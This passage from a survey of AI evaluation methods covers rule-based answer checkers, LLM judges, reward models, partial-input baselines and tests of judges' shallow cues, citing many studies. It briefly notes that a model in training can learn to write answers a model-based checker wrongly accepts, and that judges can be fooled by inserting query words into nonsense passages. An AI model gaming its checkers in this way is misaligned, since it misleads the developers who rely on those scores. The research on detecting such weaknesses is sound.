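| Longer answer | 42.7% | 56.9% | 49.8% |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 57.5% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
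| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 58.2% | 52.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| o1-mini | 67.3% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

ROUGE resembles BLEU but measures how many of the reference's words appear in the response, rather than the reverse. It did about as well as the same two reward models that predicted 77% of preferences on Chatbot Arena. All three were only a few points above chance, so the similar scores reflect the reward models' poor performance here more than any strength of ROUGE. Reward models normally work without a reference, so this task was unlike their usual one.

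Choosing answers by length alone would have done at least as well as ROUGE. In English, choosing the shorter answer would have been right about 57% of the time, the same as ROUGE. In Chinese, choosing the longer answer beat ROUGE by three points. A small labelled sample would have been enough to tell which length to prefer in each language, and the resulting rule would have matched the reward models too.

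The AI judges beat word matching by eight to ten points but fell far short of human performance. With ties included, GPT-5, a newer model, reached 62.5%, compared with 52.6% for ROUGE and 79.9% for a separate group of human experts. On a skill score that sets ROUGE at 0% and the experts at 100%, GPT-5 scored about 36%.

### Checking mathematical answers

A math problem usually has one correct answer, but that answer can be hard to recognize when it is written in a different form. Rule-based checkers extract the final answer from a response and use hand-written rules to test whether it equals the reference. For example, a checker needs a rule for units to accept "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

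These checkers accept few wrong answers but reject many correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones on answers to problems from four datasets. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). When a rule-based checker accepted an answer from a strong model, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on the hardest dataset.

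False rejections became more common as the models that wrote the answers improved. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and have more equivalent forms. A checker may therefore hold back newer models even if it was good enough for older ones.

A language model can catch many of these mistakes. Huang and colleagues gave several models only the answers that the rules had rejected. About one in six of those answers were correct. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model recovered 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. A smaller model trained specifically to check answers recovered 86% of them, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

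In the best arrangement, rules checked each answer first and a model rechecked the ones they rejected. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with rules alone and 57.3 with both. Rules alone achieved 86% of the total gain, and more training with them did not close the gap. Adding the second checker increased training time by about a quarter. However, a model in training can learn to write answers that a model-based checker wrongly accepts.

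Rules work less well when the answer is an equation, a matrix or a set instead of a number. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues give examples of failures by Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. In one, it rejected −4in where the reference was −4ni, although the two differ only in the order of the symbols and the typesetting of the i.

They also collected cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, and had human annotators decide. In the 168 cases where both annotators gave the same clear answer, o3 was right 94% of the time. The sample leaves out every case where the two checkers agreed, including any where both were wrong, so this figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy.

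The same figures show that Math-Verify also accepted wrong answers. People judged 93 of the 168 pairs not to be equivalent, and o3 was wrong in only 10 cases, so Math-Verify must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 83. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so this does not show how common false acceptances are. But it does suggest that the 99% precision on ordinary mathematics problems may not carry over to more complex answers.

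### Programs that judge search results

To compare search engines, researchers collect the documents each one returns for a query and have people grade each document's relevance. There is normally no reference answer, so a fixed rule can use only the query and the document.

The classic word-matching rule is BM25, which scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with more credit for rare words and a correction for length. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with AI judges and with a new kind of rule. For each query, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs that grade documents without a language model, using word patterns and other simple operations. They then averaged the three grades.

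The table shows agreement with professional assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on three collections of web passages graded from 0 to 3. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones.

| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written for each query | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, one passage at a time | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
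| Claude Haiku 5.5, one passage at a time | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Classifier using word features | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| BM25 with cutoffs for each grade | 0.15 | 0.06 | about 0 |

The programs did about as well as Sonnet, while BM25 was close to useless. The classifier, a logistic regression, was trained on Sonnet's grades and used the same kind of word features as the programs. It did much worse than the programs because it applies the same weights to every query. A single program for all queries did even worse.

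Unlike BM25, the programs contain knowledge about the query. For "when was the salvation army founded", part of one program looks for a sentence that mentions founding together with 1865 or 1878. Opus had put likely answers into the code, so the program was in effect matching against a reference. Programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model with open weights, had an alpha of at most 0.49 on these collections.

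The programs still fail when a passage uses words that Opus did not anticipate. For "what is cold bridging", one passage explains that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that isn't insulation. The assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2, but every program looked for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", so it got a 0.

On longer documents with more detailed requirements, the programs did worse than Sonnet did when it graded passages in batches. Their alpha was 0.39 on a collection of news articles, compared with 0.48 for Sonnet, and 0.51 on a collection of COVID-19 research, compared with 0.68.

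When Opus saw 16 graded passages for each query, alpha rose by 0.10 to 0.17 on the three web collections. The programs then beat a Sonnet judge given the same examples on two of the collections, and by a smaller margin on the third. But the researchers chose those examples to cover every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they instead used the three passages BM25 ranked highest, as an assessor could in practice, alpha barely changed.

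The programs save money only when a query has more than about 200 to 350 documents to grade. Writing them costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query, after which grading is almost free. Sonnet was cheaper on the web passages in the main test, where grading in batches cost $0.05 to $0.09 per query. The programs also give the same grades every time. People can read them, but that also means someone could design a search engine to score well on them.

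Agichtein and colleagues also ranked whole search systems with each set of grades. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. The programs scored 0.87 to 0.91 on the three web collections, and Sonnet scored 0.90 to 0.95. Grades based on text-embedding similarity agreed poorly with the assessors on individual passages in 2019 and 2020, with alphas of 0.38 and 0.25, but still ranked systems fairly well, with taus of 0.87 and 0.86.

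BM25's tau was negative in both of those years, so its ranking was worse than a random one. BM25 gives its highest grades to the passages that BM25-like search engines return, so it is biased towards those engines. The "contains" rule also made many mistakes, but they were spread fairly evenly across the models. When the goal is to rank systems, a rule's bias towards particular systems can matter more than its overall error rate.

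### Counting refusals with keywords

Keyword lists are a common way to count how often a chatbot refuses requests. Like BM25, they don't need a reference answer. Chang and colleagues used one to compare their trained models, counting a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI". By this count, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 3.7% of prompts after training with the reward model and 0.6% after training with BLEU.

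Such a list can flag responses that aren't refusals and miss some that are. It would flag a letter to a customer that begins "I'm sorry, but your order is late", which may be what the user asked for. It would miss "That isn't something I can help with", a response that politely changes the subject, or one that agrees to help and then gives nothing useful.

Comparisons between differently trained models are especially risky, because training changes the stock phrases a model uses. In the same experiment, the smaller Qwen model began 71% of its responses with "Sure!" after training with the reward model, and 52% with "Certainly!" after training with BLEU. Both openings were rare before training. Training can probably change how a model declines requests too, so the fall from 3.7% to 0.6% could reflect fewer refusals, refusals in different words, or both.

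A keyword count is good enough for a rough first look, particularly at a single model whose usual refusal wording is known. To compare models, researchers should read a random sample of responses from each one, including some that the keyword list did not flag. The unflagged responses matter most when refusals are rare. If a list correctly flags 1% of responses as refusals and misses refusals in another 3%, it will be right about 97% of responses but find only a quarter of the refusals.

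## What happens when the evaluator is not shown the question?

The rules in the previous section did best when they had a good reference answer or other information about the question. A partial-input baseline instead withholds information, usually the question. If an evaluator does nearly as well without the question, success on the test doesn't require the question. It takes separate evidence to show whether the evaluator uses the question when it has one.

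Researchers build these baselines in two ways. They can train a new evaluator that never receives the question, which measures how well the rest of the input predicts the labels. They can also remove the question from the input of an already trained evaluator, which measures how much that evaluator depends on it.

Some evaluators have scored surprisingly well without the question. Translation metrics trained without the source text have outranked established metrics, and some reward models for mathematics choose solutions almost as well when the problem is deleted. But these reward models do much worse when given the wrong problem, so they do use the problem when it is there.

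### Guessing the label from one sentence

The idea became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a program reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. A program given only the hypothesis should not be able to predict either label.

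In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the test examples in SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, and 52% to 54% in the more varied MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%.

The clues came from shortcuts that crowd workers took when they had to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. They often made a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody", an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal", and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose. Entailed hypotheses also tended to be short and neutral ones long. Gururangan and colleagues cite parallel work by Poliak and colleagues that found similar patterns in several other datasets.

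Language models also leave clues in the text they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that were not shown the premise do well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on such hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so different models may leave similar clues. This is a concern for preference data because language models write many of the responses.

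### What these scores leave open

A partial-input baseline may score low because it is too weak to find a dataset's shallow cues, so a low score does not prove that the dataset has none. On SNLI, one hypothesis-only classifier that counts single words reached 64%, while one built on the language model BERT reached 72%.

A cue can also lie in the relation between the two parts of the input. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a rule that answers "entailment" in these cases would be right about 96% of the time without any understanding of either sentence. A classifier that receives only one of the sentences could not discover this rule. For chatbots, the equivalent rule would choose the response that repeats more of the question's words. That rule could score very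 well on a dataset even if a judge without the question scored 50%, so researchers should test word overlap separately.

A high score from a classifier that sees only part of the input does not prove that a model given the full input ignores the rest. Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which their classifier got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. A model that used only the same clues as the classifier would get almost none of the hard examples right. The best of three models given the full input got 72.7% of the hard SNLI examples right and 93.4% of the easy ones, so it was probably using the premise a good deal.

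Gururangan and colleagues put more weight on the 21-point gap and conclude that the models rely heavily on the clues. That is plausible, but the hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons. The same paper points out that the hard examples still contain clues. Removing the easy contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral sentences, which creates a new clue.

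### Translation metrics without the source text

In machine translation, a metric is an evaluator that scores translations. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks metrics by how well they agree with human ratings. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested that ranking with three "sentinel" metrics that should do badly in it. They trained all three on human ratings from 2017 to 2022, starting from the same multilingual language model, but each received only one part of the usual input:

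- The candidate-only sentinel gets the translation. It can assess whether the text is fluent, but not whether it means the same as the source.
- The source-only sentinel gets the text to be translated.
- The reference-only sentinel gets a human translation of that text.

The last two have no information about the translation they are scoring, so they must give every translation of a sentence the same score.

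In WMT's 2023 ranking on individual passages, the sentinel metric that sees only the candidate translation would have come 10th of 33. Its average agreement with people was 0.626, slightly above the 0.622 for COMET and BLEURT-20, two established metrics that also receive a reference translation.

The other two sentinels did well when the ranking compared translations of different sentences. Suppose people rate two translations of an easy sentence at 95 and 90, and two translations of a hard one at 60 and 55. A source-only metric that gives 92 to both easy translations and 58 to both hard ones has a correlation of 0.99 with the human ratings, but it can't be used to pick the better translation of either sentence. The chest X-ray study described earlier had the same problem, since the kind of question predicted most of the errors.

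Perrella and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations for Chinese-to-English translation in three ways. They pooled all translations, grouped them by the system that produced them, or grouped them by source text. Metrics that a significance test could not separate share a rank, which is why the last column runs only to 14:

| Metric | Rank, all pooled | Rank, grouped by system | Rank, grouped by source |
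|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Source-only sentinel | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| GEMBA-MQM (uses GPT-4) | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 20 | 11 |

Grouping by source correctly puts the two sentinels that ignore the translation in last place. It also moves GEMBA-MQM from seventh to first. Perrella and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 was not trained specifically on human translation ratings, so it had less opportunity to learn which sentences tend to get low ratings. XCOMET-Ensemble was trained on such ratings and still came second, so it had learned much more than sentence difficulty.

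Pooling is sometimes appropriate. An agency deciding which translations in a large batch need a human editor has to compare translations of different sentences, and a metric that identifies difficult sentences is useful for that. But the metric should then outperform the source-only sentinel, which can identify difficult sentences before they are translated.

### Choosing a ranking method with sentinels

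Later researchers have used the sentinels to choose between ranking methods. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared four methods on 26 metrics for English-to-German translation:

| Ranking method | Candidate-only | Source-only | Reference-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all pooled | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Pearson correlation within each source, averaged | 11 | 25 | 25 |
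| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 6 | 25 | 25 |
| Pairwise difference correlation | 16 | 25 | 25 |

DiIanni and Deutsch propose the last method themselves. It takes the difference in score between each pair of translations of the same source, pools these differences across all sources, and correlates them with the differences in human ratings. Large differences therefore count for more than small ones. Pairwise accuracy counts all differences equally, and DiIanni and Deutsch think this is why it favours the candidate-only sentinel. A metric can do well on pairwise accuracy by catching many small errors of style while missing a few serious errors of meaning.

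Ranking the candidate-only sentinel low does not by itself justify a method, because the method could do that by undervaluing fluency. The sentinel's right rank also depends on which systems are in the test. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) explains that human rankings of systems mostly follow either fluency or accuracy of meaning, whichever varies more among the systems. If every system gets the meaning right, a metric that measures only fluency deserves a high rank.

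DiIanni and Deutsch therefore added a second check, in which they treated two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. On English-to-German data from 2023, their method ranked these ratings first and second, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This result supports their method, although an evaluator can score higher than human raters without being a better judge.

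### A missing source and a wrong one

A finished metric can also be tested by giving it the wrong source. Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, did this for COMET and MetricX, which both normally use the source, the translation and a reference. They shuffled the source texts and correlated the resulting scores with the normal ones. They also tested versions of the metrics that take no source at all. These are the average correlations on two collections of speech:

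| Input | COMET, TED talks | COMET, European Parliament | MetricX, TED talks | MetricX, European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Wrong source | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.585 | 0.508 |

COMET's scores barely changed when it was given the wrong source. For individual translation systems, the correlation between scores with the correct and wrong source was never below 0.978. Cettolo and colleagues suggest that COMET gives the source far less weight than the reference. This does little harm when the reference is good, since a good reference carries most of the source's meaning. When the reference is wrong, COMET's score is unlikely to reflect the conflict with the source.

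MetricX's scores changed drastically when it was given the wrong source, but stayed close to normal when it was given no source. Removing information and replacing it are therefore different tests, and removal alone might suggest that MetricX hardly uses the source.

### Reward models without the problem

The same contrast appears in reward models for mathematics. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had language models write several solutions to each problem and a reward model choose the best. They then repeated the choice after changing what the reward model received. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for Skywork and 8 for the others:

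| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model (1.5B) | Llama outcome model (8B) | Llama process model (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Problem removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

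Without seeing the problem, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of their gain over no selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that the problem matters less than the solution steps. Their results support this for the two process models, but for the outcome model, removing the problem reduced the gain about as much as removing half the solution. The Skywork figures are weak evidence either way, because choosing among 16 solutions gained only 2.1 points to begin with.

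A reward model can evaluate a solution without seeing the problem because the solution usually repeats much of it. If a solution says that 3 boxes of 12 eggs make 38 eggs, the model can detect the mistake from the solution alone. But if the problem also said that 10 eggs were broken and the solution left this out, the model could miss the omission because the arithmetic could look correct.

When given the wrong problem, the two Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection. They must therefore have been comparing the solution with the problem, even though they could do fairly well without seeing it. In this case, a strong partial-input result would have been misleading about how the full model works.

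Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the problem, which changed a Skywork reward model's scores more than deleting the problem did. They take this as a sign that reward models check for consistency instead of understanding the reasoning. However, a solution to the original problem is usually wrong for the new numbers, so a good evaluator should also give it a lower score. A better test would use solutions that match the problem's numbers but contain bad reasoning.

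### Reward models with the wrong prompt

Reward models for general chat also give a response a much lower score when it is paired with the wrong prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, and scored each one with its own prompt and with four randomly chosen others. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations. The correct prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. Prompts that asked for something different but related still lowered scores by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations.

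One possible objection is that some prompts produce high scores whatever the response. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same sentence thanking the user and promising to help. The original prompt then beat the four random ones 19% to 21% of the time. This result was almost certain, because the original prompt has no special connection to a fixed reply and is effectively another random prompt.

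The related prompts are a more useful comparison because a language model wrote them, so they may differ systematically from real ones. With the fixed reply, five of seven reward models scored the original prompt above its three related prompts 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The other two did so 43% and 47% of the time. Part of those two models' apparent sensitivity to related prompts therefore comes from the prompts themselves, not from how well the response fits them.

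Both findings are compatible with the small effect of removing a mathematics problem. A response can partly make up for a missing prompt, but a wrong prompt contradicts it. Chat responses also tend to repeat less of the prompt than mathematical solutions do. The two studies also measure different things. Xu and colleagues mainly test which solution to a problem ranks first, while *Poolwise* measures how far a single response's score falls. If a change of prompt lowered all the candidates' scores equally, the scores could fall a long way without changing which candidate ranks first.

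*Poolwise* also runs a test that comes closer to removing the prompt, by replacing every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond." On an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, the correlation between the average score for a prompt's responses and their average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. Without the prompt, a reward model may still rank the answers to one question, but its scores no longer show which questions got good answers. However, some of the fall may occur because a generic instruction is an unusual input for a reward model.

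### Comparing answers to different prompts

That loss matters when developers filter a whole dataset by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. The usual training on pairs depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it does not teach a reward model to compare responses to different prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score before filtering might therefore seem sensible.

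Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with HelpSteer, estimating each prompt's average score from 12 separately generated responses. They kept the top 30% of responses and averaged their human helpfulness ratings, which range from 0 to 4. Random selection gave an average of 2.83, and selecting by the unadjusted scores gave 3.20 to 3.33. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the unadjusted results by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it didn't change the ranking within each prompt. The differences between prompts must therefore have contained useful information.

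They also tested a partial-input baseline that gave every response to a prompt the same score, so, like the source-only sentinel, it could not separate good answers from bad answers to the same question. The responses it selected had average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. Its gain over random selection was 41% to 78% of the gain from the reward models' own scores in the same test.

This advantage depends on the data. In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts, but in HelpSteer2 almost none does. The researchers also detected no difference in how well a model trained on the filtered responses performed when they subtracted the averages before filtering.

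### Errors that the answer alone cannot reveal

An evaluator cannot detect some errors without the information withheld from it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. An AI judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

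A more capable judge would have had the same difficulty. The same reply would be correct if the passages contained no prices and wrong if they did. A judge that receives only the reply cannot tell the two cases apart unless it happens to know what the passages contain.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the effect of withholding the source on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against source documents. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so chance is 50%. Three judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Showing the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

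The judge does not need to see the full source. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that it found with the full source. But the evaluator then has to select the right passages, and a mistake in selection can hide an error completely.

Withholding information does more damage when a system acts on the judge's comments. In a test of following instructions, a system's first answers met 84% of the constraints. After the system revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70%. Telling the system to revise without any comments raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but many judges never receive the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A smaller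 follow-up imitated this by showing the judge the user's request without the constraints, and the judge's comments did nearly as much damage.

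## How can we tell whether a judge uses a shallow cue?

A word count, or a judge that never sees the question, can match a full judge's accuracy without working the same way. Equal accuracy is a reason to suspect that the full judge relies on a shallow cue, but other tests are needed to show whether it does.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so to demonstrate a harmful bias, researchers have to show both that a judge's verdicts depend on length and that this dependence makes the verdicts worse. Many studies show only that the verdicts depend on length.

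### Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's

The regressions that predict human choices from readable features can also predict a judge's verdicts. Fitting the same model to both shows which features the judge weighs differently from people.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) did this for scientific questions, using answers that cite their sources. Its main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs in which researchers clearly preferred one answer. Four open-weight judges compared the same pairs in both orders. The regression adjusted for the AI systems that wrote the answers and for the kind of question. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Effects in brackets are not statistically significant.

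| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources cited | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Length | (−1.2) | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content the other response lacks | 4.2 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 9.2 |

The variety of sources affected the judges three to four times as much as it affected people. Three of the four judges also strongly favoured longer responses, but the researchers did not. The exception was Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically to judge. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions.

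Some of these differences may come from noise in the human votes, because a person who votes partly at random will show a weaker effect for every feature. Most of the human effects are small. Relative to the effect of new content, the variety of sources had a slightly smaller effect on Gemma's and Qwen's judgments than on people's. Noise is a less likely explanation for the difference in length preference, because random voting can shrink a preference for longer responses but would not normally reverse it.

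A judge that differs from people is also not necessarily wrong. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 pairs from another dataset, ResearchQA, where people strongly favoured longer responses (21.4 points). The same three judges favoured them by only 5.9 to 11.2 points, so compared with people, they seem biased towards length in one dataset and against it in the other. People in ResearchQA also penalized responses whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. None of the judges reliably did, which looks more like a real fault.

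A regression can test only the features that researchers include. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* instead finds 32 features in the responses' embeddings, as Movva and colleagues did for human choices. On 27,734 pairs, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and acceptance of uncertainty, while people leaned the other way.

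Only 18 of the 32 features had descriptions that held up on new pairs. The features predicted the judges' verdicts with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66, while neural networks trained on the same embeddings reached 0.81 to 0.84. The features therefore captured less than half of the networks' improvement over chance, so a judge could rely heavily on something that none of the features describes.

In the same paper, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes in about 30% of pairs on Reddit posts asking for legal or academic advice, while guessing would give 50%. The judge's preferences may differ greatly from Reddit users', but a labelling error could produce the same figure, so the result needs checking.

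Regression weights also don't show whether a judge assessed the responses' attributes incorrectly or assessed them correctly but gave weight to the wrong ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by having 21 judges choose an overall winner and separately compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. With two judges excluded for severe position bias, judges that chose different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of an attribute. Agreement was much lower for factual accuracy (64.2%) and for the correctness of the final answer (66.0%).

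### Changing one cue at a time

In ordinary data, longer responses may also be better organized or more accurate, and a regression can adjust only for properties that have been measured. An experiment that changes one property and leaves everything else alone gives stronger evidence about whether the judge uses that property.

Hou and colleagues ran such an experiment on the reference lists in ResearchQA. They altered the list in one of the two responses and left the response's text unchanged. Shuffling the words in titles or changing the publication years made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that response, so the judges were responding to the references. But random past years reduced their preference for the response more than future years, which are obviously impossible. A judge looking for errors should have reacted at least as strongly to the impossible dates.

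Length and tone are harder to change without changing something else. A language model can rewrite a response to be more cheerful, but it may also correct the spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each response twice.

In one test they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave one such review a score of −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel costs two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares only the two rewritten versions, so it correctly estimates the effect as zero:

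effect = average score of rewrites with the property − average score of matching rewrites without it

RATE assumes that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the property. In the vowel test, as the researchers added more typos, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from the original reviews became increasingly wrong.

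For real reward models, simply comparing the scores of long and short responses gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

That conclusion is less certain than the vowel result, because length doesn't fit the assumptions as well. Shortening a response removes detail, and the model that lengthens it again can't restore it, so RATE may measure the effect of padding. A small effect would mean that reward models don't reward padding much, but the detail that makes real responses longer could still raise their scores.

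### Edits with a known right answer

RATE measures how much a property affects a reward model's score, but not whether that effect is wrong. An edit can also show whether the effect is wrong if the correct score is clear in advance.

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested AI judges that grade search results from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They inserted the search query into passages of 100 random words, which should still get a 0 because they are nonsense. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a 3. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the nine models tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

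Inserting the query into real but irrelevant passages fooled the judges more often than inserting it into nonsense passages, but GPT-4 mostly raised the grade only to 1. The instructions define 1 as related to the query without answering it, which fairly describes a passage that now contains the query. The nonsense passages are therefore clearer evidence of error, though they are less realistic.

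Unedited passages showed a similar pattern. Those that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. A judge's agreement with human assessors only partly predicted its error on the edited passages. Across models and prompts, the correlation was −0.68, so agreement accounted for a little under half of the variation in error.

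How a score should change after an edit depends on what the evaluator is supposed to measure. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), an AI agent reads a description of the evaluator and designs suitable edits. This approach comes from metamorphic testing, a way to test software when nobody knows the exact correct output but people know how it should change when the input changes. In one test, the agent took a neutral text about a neighbourhood programme and added a sentence that belittled the residents' association without swearing, which should not lower the toxicity score.

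Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with a fixed library of tests on five evaluators, which scored faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity:

| | SANE | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of test that passed validation | 77 | 21 |
| Kinds of test that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Evaluators in which tests found a fault | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Rank correlation with human-labelled results | 0.85 | 0.10 |

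SANE's tests had better coverage than the library's, but a smaller share of them found a fault (40%, compared with 48%). Some of the faults may be random variation, because each evaluator ran only once per input and a single failure was enough to count as a fault.

The last row gives some evidence that judges that fail more of these tests are also wrong more often. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how many faithfulness tests they passed, and compared this ranking with how well each model detected summaries that people had labelled unfaithful. SANE had 165 test cases for this comparison and the library had 55, so part of SANE's advantage may come from having more cases. GPT-5.2 screened the tests for validity, and people did not check the results.

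### Pairs in which the cue points to the worse response

A conflict set tests directly whether a cue leads a judge to the wrong answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, LLMBar. Each of its 319 adversarial pairs contains one response that follows the user's instruction and one that looks better but doesn't follow it.

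For the largest group of response pairs, the researchers took an instruction and found a similar one. A weak language model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. The second response is often more polished but follows the wrong instruction. For other groups, GPT-4 wrote the misleading instruction or the bad response, or the researchers wrote the pair by hand. They then discarded pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right, and checked the rest themselves.

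LLMBar also has 100 "natural" pairs from existing datasets, filtered so that one response is objectively better. These were the first results:

| Evaluator | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward model trained on AI labels | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| Agreement between two experts | 90% | 95% |

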